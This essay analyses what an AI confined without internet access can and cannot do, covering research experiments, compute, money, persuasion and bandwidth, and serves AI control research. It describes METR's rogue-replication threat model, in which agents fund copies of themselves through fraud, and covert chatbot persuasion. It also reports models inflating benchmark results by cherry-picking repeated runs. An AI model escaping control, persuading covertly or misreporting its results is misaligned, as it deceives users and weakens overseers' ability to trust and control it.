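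Biology is less favourable to a confined AI than chemistry is, because much of it depends on accidents of evolution. For example, the AI couldn't work out which receptors human liver cells carry from the equations of quantum mechanics. The success of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows how much an AI can learn from a good record of experiments. But that record included about 170,000 protein structures, which laboratories had measured over half a century.

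### AI research needs only computers

Experiments in AI research are different because they run on computers, which can be inside the box. A researcher tests a new training method by training a model with it and measuring the result. A confined AI with enough processors can do the same, so in this field it can be an active learner without any outside connection.

Epoch AI tested how well this works by asking two models to invent a better way of training language models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

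GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, and Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol achieved 35% on a more generous measure that ignores how much its method slowed down training. Its gain seems to have come from methods it already knew. Both models exaggerated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best. When ten runs differ only by chance, the best is on average about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, so keeping only the best makes a useless method look like an improvement. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

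These results are poor, but confinement doesn't seem to be the main reason. Owen and Bye also report on two newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method from memory, and Fable 5.1 gave up trying to rebuild it after several bad results. Neither matched the original. An AI with internet access could have looked the paper up, which would probably have helped about as much as remembering it. So internet access might have raised the scores, but the models would still have had trouble making the idea work.

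A different test from a few months earlier gave much better results. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models without internet access tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The starting recipe took 3,290 training steps to reach a set level of accuracy, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 cut this to 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap between the starting recipe and the human record. Opus 5 closed 54%, and GPT-5.6 Sol 36%.

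Fable 5 therefore did best on Prime Intellect's task but very badly on Epoch AI's, where Sol beat it. Prime Intellect's task gave a clear score after every run, and models could solve it by combining and tuning known techniques. None of the 18 models produced a fundamentally new method, which is what Epoch AI's task asked for. A confined AI seems to be good at research where it can make steady progress towards a known goal, and much weaker where it first has to work out which approach to take.

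The strong models differed from the weak ones in how well they experimented. Training results vary by chance, and Prime Intellect had given the models an estimate of this noise that was slightly too large.

In 62 of about 100 runs, the model measured the noise itself instead of trusting that figure, and those runs were mostly near the top of the ranking. In 42, it also discovered, without being told, that repeating a run with identical settings gives a slightly different result, because the processors aren't perfectly consistent. This second kind of noise is much smaller, so a model that knew about it could compare two recipes more precisely without using more compute. The models learned this through experiments they chose themselves, entirely inside the box.

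Internet access may have a drawback in this kind of work. In a similar experiment that May, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two older models could read other people's latest submissions online. The better one reached 2,930 steps, ahead of the human record at the time, 2,990. But both models depended on human ideas to keep improving, and when the rules required original ideas, they couldn't beat the baseline. In the later experiment, Prime Intellect gave some models a tool for searching papers and had the impression, from a few runs, that the models without it were "slightly more creative". The two experiments are only loosely comparable, because the models, the rules and the amount of computing all changed, but a newer model without the internet got much further than an older one with it, as also happened on Humanity's Last Exam.

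Both tests use problems that a program can score. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that much of AI research can't be scored this way, and describes two harder cases. In each, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Choosing a good question and recognising a convincing answer were harder for the agents than running the experiments.

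A confined AI is also limited to experiments that fit on its computers. Some training methods that work on a small model fail on a large one, and an AI with only small computers couldn't test for this. At a leading AI company, though, the largest computers are already inside the confined system, so internet access would add little computing power.

### What a connection adds to an experiment

Internet access alone allows few physical experiments, since an AI can't mix two chemicals or grow a cell culture through a web browser. Some laboratories take orders online, but the AI would need money and someone willing to accept the order. Without those, a connected AI trying to find out whether a new compound is toxic is in much the same position as a confined one.

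Physical experiments are also slow whether or not the AI is confined, so confinement adds proportionally little delay, provided that the operators are willing to run the experiments. Suppose an AI needs ten experiments that take two weeks each, and each depends on the result of the last. With a direct line to the laboratory, the AI would finish in 140 days. If it is confined and its operators take a day to pass on each request, it would finish in 150 days, about 7% later.

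Confinement slows an AI's experiments most when they involve live websites, online markets or people's reactions to messages, where the answers come back quickly and exist only outside the box. A website may answer a request in a tenth of a second, so a connected AI can ask ten questions, each depending on the last answer, in one second. Through the same operators, that would take ten days. The confined AI could send its questions in batches, as with the 1,000 versions of the program, and get the same information from 27 questions in three days, but that is still about 260,000 times as long as one second.

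## Computers, money and people

Besides looking things up, an AI with internet access can rent computers, earn and spend money, and deal with thousands of people at once. These activities mainly increase its power, but dealing with people can also improve its ability, because they point out its mistakes.

### Processors inside and outside

A confined AI in a leading developer's data center may already have more computing power than it could ever rent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers used in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers, measured in H100s, a widely used Nvidia processor. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of actual deals put the rent for an H100 at $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, or about $24,000 a year. The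 last column of the table is calculated from that yearly rent.

| Developer | Equivalent number of H100s | 90% range | Rent for as many, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | $42 billion |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | $38 billion |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | $29 billion |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | $24 billion |
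| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | $15 billion |

A connected AI with a million dollars could rent about 42 H100s for a year. A large model typically needs several of them just to run.

A confined AI gets only part of its developer's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve customers, and many research projects compete for the rest. But even 1% of the research half is about 8,700 H100s, which would cost about $209 million a year to rent. Only AIs at large developers have this advantage. An AI confined to a hospital's own server with eight processors would benefit greatly from another 42 processors.

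A developer can give a confined AI more processors without connecting it to the internet. The largest AI data center in November 2026, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana, could draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

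Much of the world's computing power is elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers' combined share was probably less than half of the total at the end of 2025. The rest is in use, though, and large blocks of it are expensive. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for one SpaceXAI data center, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of another.

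In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described a "rogue replication" threat model in which AI agents operate outside anyone's control, earn money and spend it on computers to run more copies of themselves. METR estimated that the agents would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the market for one common type of email fraud. At the October 2026 price, $300 million a year would rent about 12,500 H100s. That is about 3% of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2024 and 0.7% of what it had a year later, by Epoch AI's estimates.

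AI agents have become far more capable since METR wrote, so they might earn much more than that. But they would be renting GPUs in a tight market. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in spring 2026 that H100 rents had risen by 40% as AI companies competed for the available supply.

### The stronger model may be the one inside

Existing AIs inside the laboratories can be stronger than the connected ones the public uses. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones. The companies have struggled to make them safe enough to release. People inside and outside the companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

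These internal models are stronger because they are newer, not because they are confined, and each would presumably do better still with a connection. But their lead can outweigh what they lose by being offline. On Humanity's Last Exam, removing search and other tools lowered a model's score about as much as switching to a somewhat older model, so an internal model one generation ahead could do as well without the internet as a public model does with it.

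A developer can also spend far more on a single problem inside. OpenAI has around a billion users, and half of its computing power at the end of 2025 comes to one H100 for every 1,150 of them. An internal project with 1,000 H100s therefore has as much computing power as 1.15 million average users. (Users aren't all active at once, so each gets more than this while waiting for an answer.)

Most of Mills's sources are anonymous, but the Riemann proof and OpenAI's October results, which both relied on unreleased models, support them in mathematics.

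A model kept inside a company isn't necessarily confined, since staff may let it use the internet. Some people Mills spoke to would like the strongest models to stay inside the leading companies, and outsiders to get access through products in fields such as science and mathematics. If those models were also offline, confined AIs would be stronger than those with internet access, reversing the usual gap.

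### What contact with many people adds

People who use a connected AI tell it things that no library contains, for example that its instructions for a certain printer don't work. This feedback can be valuable even when there is very little of it. Each of the 21,500 human judgements collected for WebGPT recorded which of two answers was better, so together they contained at most 21,500 bits, or less than 3 kilobytes.

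Operators could easily bring that much feedback to a confined AI, but they would have to collect it first. Judgements of an older model's answers would be only partly useful, because a new model makes different mistakes. Operators would need to show people the confined AI's own answers and bring back their reactions.

Paying people for this is fairly cheap. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 participants talked to a language model about relationships every day for five days. The Google DeepMind researchers paid them $20 an hour. Sessions averaged 26 minutes, so they cost about $43,000 in total. A connected AI would have to pay similar rates unless it had a product that people wanted to use. A popular product is a much bigger advantage, because its users provide feedback for free and may even pay to use it.

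Money would also let a connected AI hire people. At $20 an hour, a million dollars buys 50,000 hours of work, or about 25 full-time workers for a year. A confined AI depends on its operators for labor, but a large company may be able to assign far more than 25 people to a promising project.

### Practice at persuasion

An AI that talks to millions of people might also become very good at persuading them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how much practice helps. They had language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues and measured how far people's agreement moved on a 100-point scale.

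Researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open models, and one small model improved from about 6 points to 9. Leading commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. A confined AI could do the same training if its operators gave it the recorded conversations.

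Personal information, such as a person's age, politics and reasons for holding an opinion, helped even less, adding 0.43 points on average. In a debate experiment, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), GPT-4 did not do statistically significantly better with personal details than without (P = 0.07). The paper originally reported a significant difference, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) acknowledged a calculation error in *Author Correction*. The experiment was small, so its results are consistent with anything from no benefit to a large one.

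Knowing little about the people it talks to probably doesn't make a confined AI much less persuasive, as long as it doesn't guess about them. In two studies of appeals for donations, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that messages tailored to the wrong kind of person raised less money than generic ones. Correctly tailored messages did better than generic ones in only one of the two studies.

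Repeated contact can also have little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation allowed it. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much.

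The two groups differed in how much they heard about the subject as well as in how many conversations they had. Four in ten people in the first group never encountered the subject, and the chatbot usually mentioned it only briefly to the rest. So the experiment mainly shows that everyday use provides few opportunities to persuade. A confined AI's operators come to it with a question and want to hear the answer, so their conversations are more like the single open one, although operators are probably warier than people in a survey.

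With enough users, even a tiny persuasive effect gives an AI a lot of power. Velez and colleagues estimate that eight weeks of secret persuasion would shift a yes-or-no vote by about one percentage point. The estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect, but a one-point shift among a billion users would be 10 million votes. A confined AI with 50 operators can't have an effect on that scale by talking, however persuasive it is.

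### Forty bits a second

Talking to people is also a slow way for a confined AI to move information. Speech carries an average of 39 bits a second, according to a 2019 study of 17 languages by the linguist Christophe Coupé and colleagues. One gigabyte is 8 billion bits, so speaking it would take more than six years without a break, while a gigabit link would carry it in eight seconds.

A gigabyte of plain English text would take less time, because text files use more bits than necessary to encode the words. It contains roughly 170 million words, which someone speaking at 150 words a minute could read aloud in about two years.

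A confined AI can receive much more data if staff bring it files. With a new one-terabyte drive every morning, it receives an average of 93 million bits a second, nearly a tenth of what the gigabit link carries. The files may be up to a day behind the live web, which matters mainly for news.

Staff can carry files out just as easily, but somebody usually has to understand what is in them. A person who reads 240 words a minute gets through about 115,000 words in an eight-hour day, and a language model can write that much in under an hour. A verifier can remove the need for a person to read it all. Reading the Riemann proof at one line a second would take more than six months without sleep, but Lean can check it instead.

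Slowing an AI down and shortening its replies also makes it less persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people who included world-champion debaters. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The AI moved opinions by 4.1 points more than debaters who had practised against it. This advantage disappeared when the researchers held the AI to human length and speed.

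The AI seems to have won mainly by making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 at human speed. The accuracy of the claims made little difference. These conversations were all written, but the result suggests that an AI limited to the pace of speech might be about as persuasive as a very good human debater.

### Advice that people carry out

A slow channel limits how much an AI can explain, but a short message can still have large effects. Suppose a confined AI and its operators have the same list of a billion possible drugs, and the AI picks the most promising one. It can send its choice in 30 bits, less than a second of speech, and if the drug works, it could change millions of lives.

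The people who make and test the drug can refuse, like Alice in Yudkowsky and Soares's example. But they bring money, equipment and legal authority that an AI acting alone on the internet would take a long time to get.

At a large developer, this indirect influence could exceed what a connected AI could manage by itself. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. If a confined AI found a way to do the same work with 1% less computing, the company would save about $500 million a year, more than the $300 million in the earlier example of AI agents supporting themselves through fraud. But the company, not the AI, would decide how to spend the savings.

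Operators can reduce this reach, but not remove it, by asking only for answers they can check or by using the AI in a narrow field. Either choice also makes the AI less useful.

### Connecting it later

Suppose a developer connects an AI to the internet after a year of confinement. The AI would get some of what it lacked almost at once, but other things would take as long to get as they would have a year earlier.

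| What the AI lacked | Time to catch up | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's election result | Seconds | One search |
| A terabyte of documents | About two hours | The speed of a gigabit link |
| A few rented processors | Hours | Money, and whether any are free |
| Hundreds of thousands of processors | Months | Contracts, delivery and installation |
| A large income | Months or years | Finding customers |
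| People's trust | Months | Their experience of the AI |
| Ten two-week experiments, each depending on the last | 20 weeks | The experiments themselves |

The AI can search its new documents as soon as they arrive. If its developers want it to know the material without looking it up, they have to train it further, which takes longer. The AI would also need some practice with live websites, though the search skills models learned from invented pages transferred to Google with little difficulty.

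Earning a large income is much slower, even with extraordinary growth. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, doubling about every seven weeks. An AI that started with an income of $1 million a year and grew as fast would need about 17 months to reach $1 billion a year. A small business can sometimes grow faster, but most never grow nearly that fast.

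Money doesn't immediately buy large numbers of computers either. CoreWeave, which rents out AI processors, said in May 2025 that installing new hardware took about three months, though by the end of that year it had cut this to weeks.

Trust grows slowly too. Velez and colleagues had participants use the chatbot regularly for four weeks before their experiment began, and average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. Akbulut and colleagues found that how close people felt to a model and how useful they thought it was depended more on repeated exposure than on whether it had personal information about them. So an AI can't make up for a lack of past contact just by reading people's files.

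The developer could shorten some of these delays by giving the AI money on its first day, or by letting it act in the company's name. A two-week experiment can't be finished in an hour, but the operators could run the AI's experiments while it is still confined, so that it has the results before it goes online.
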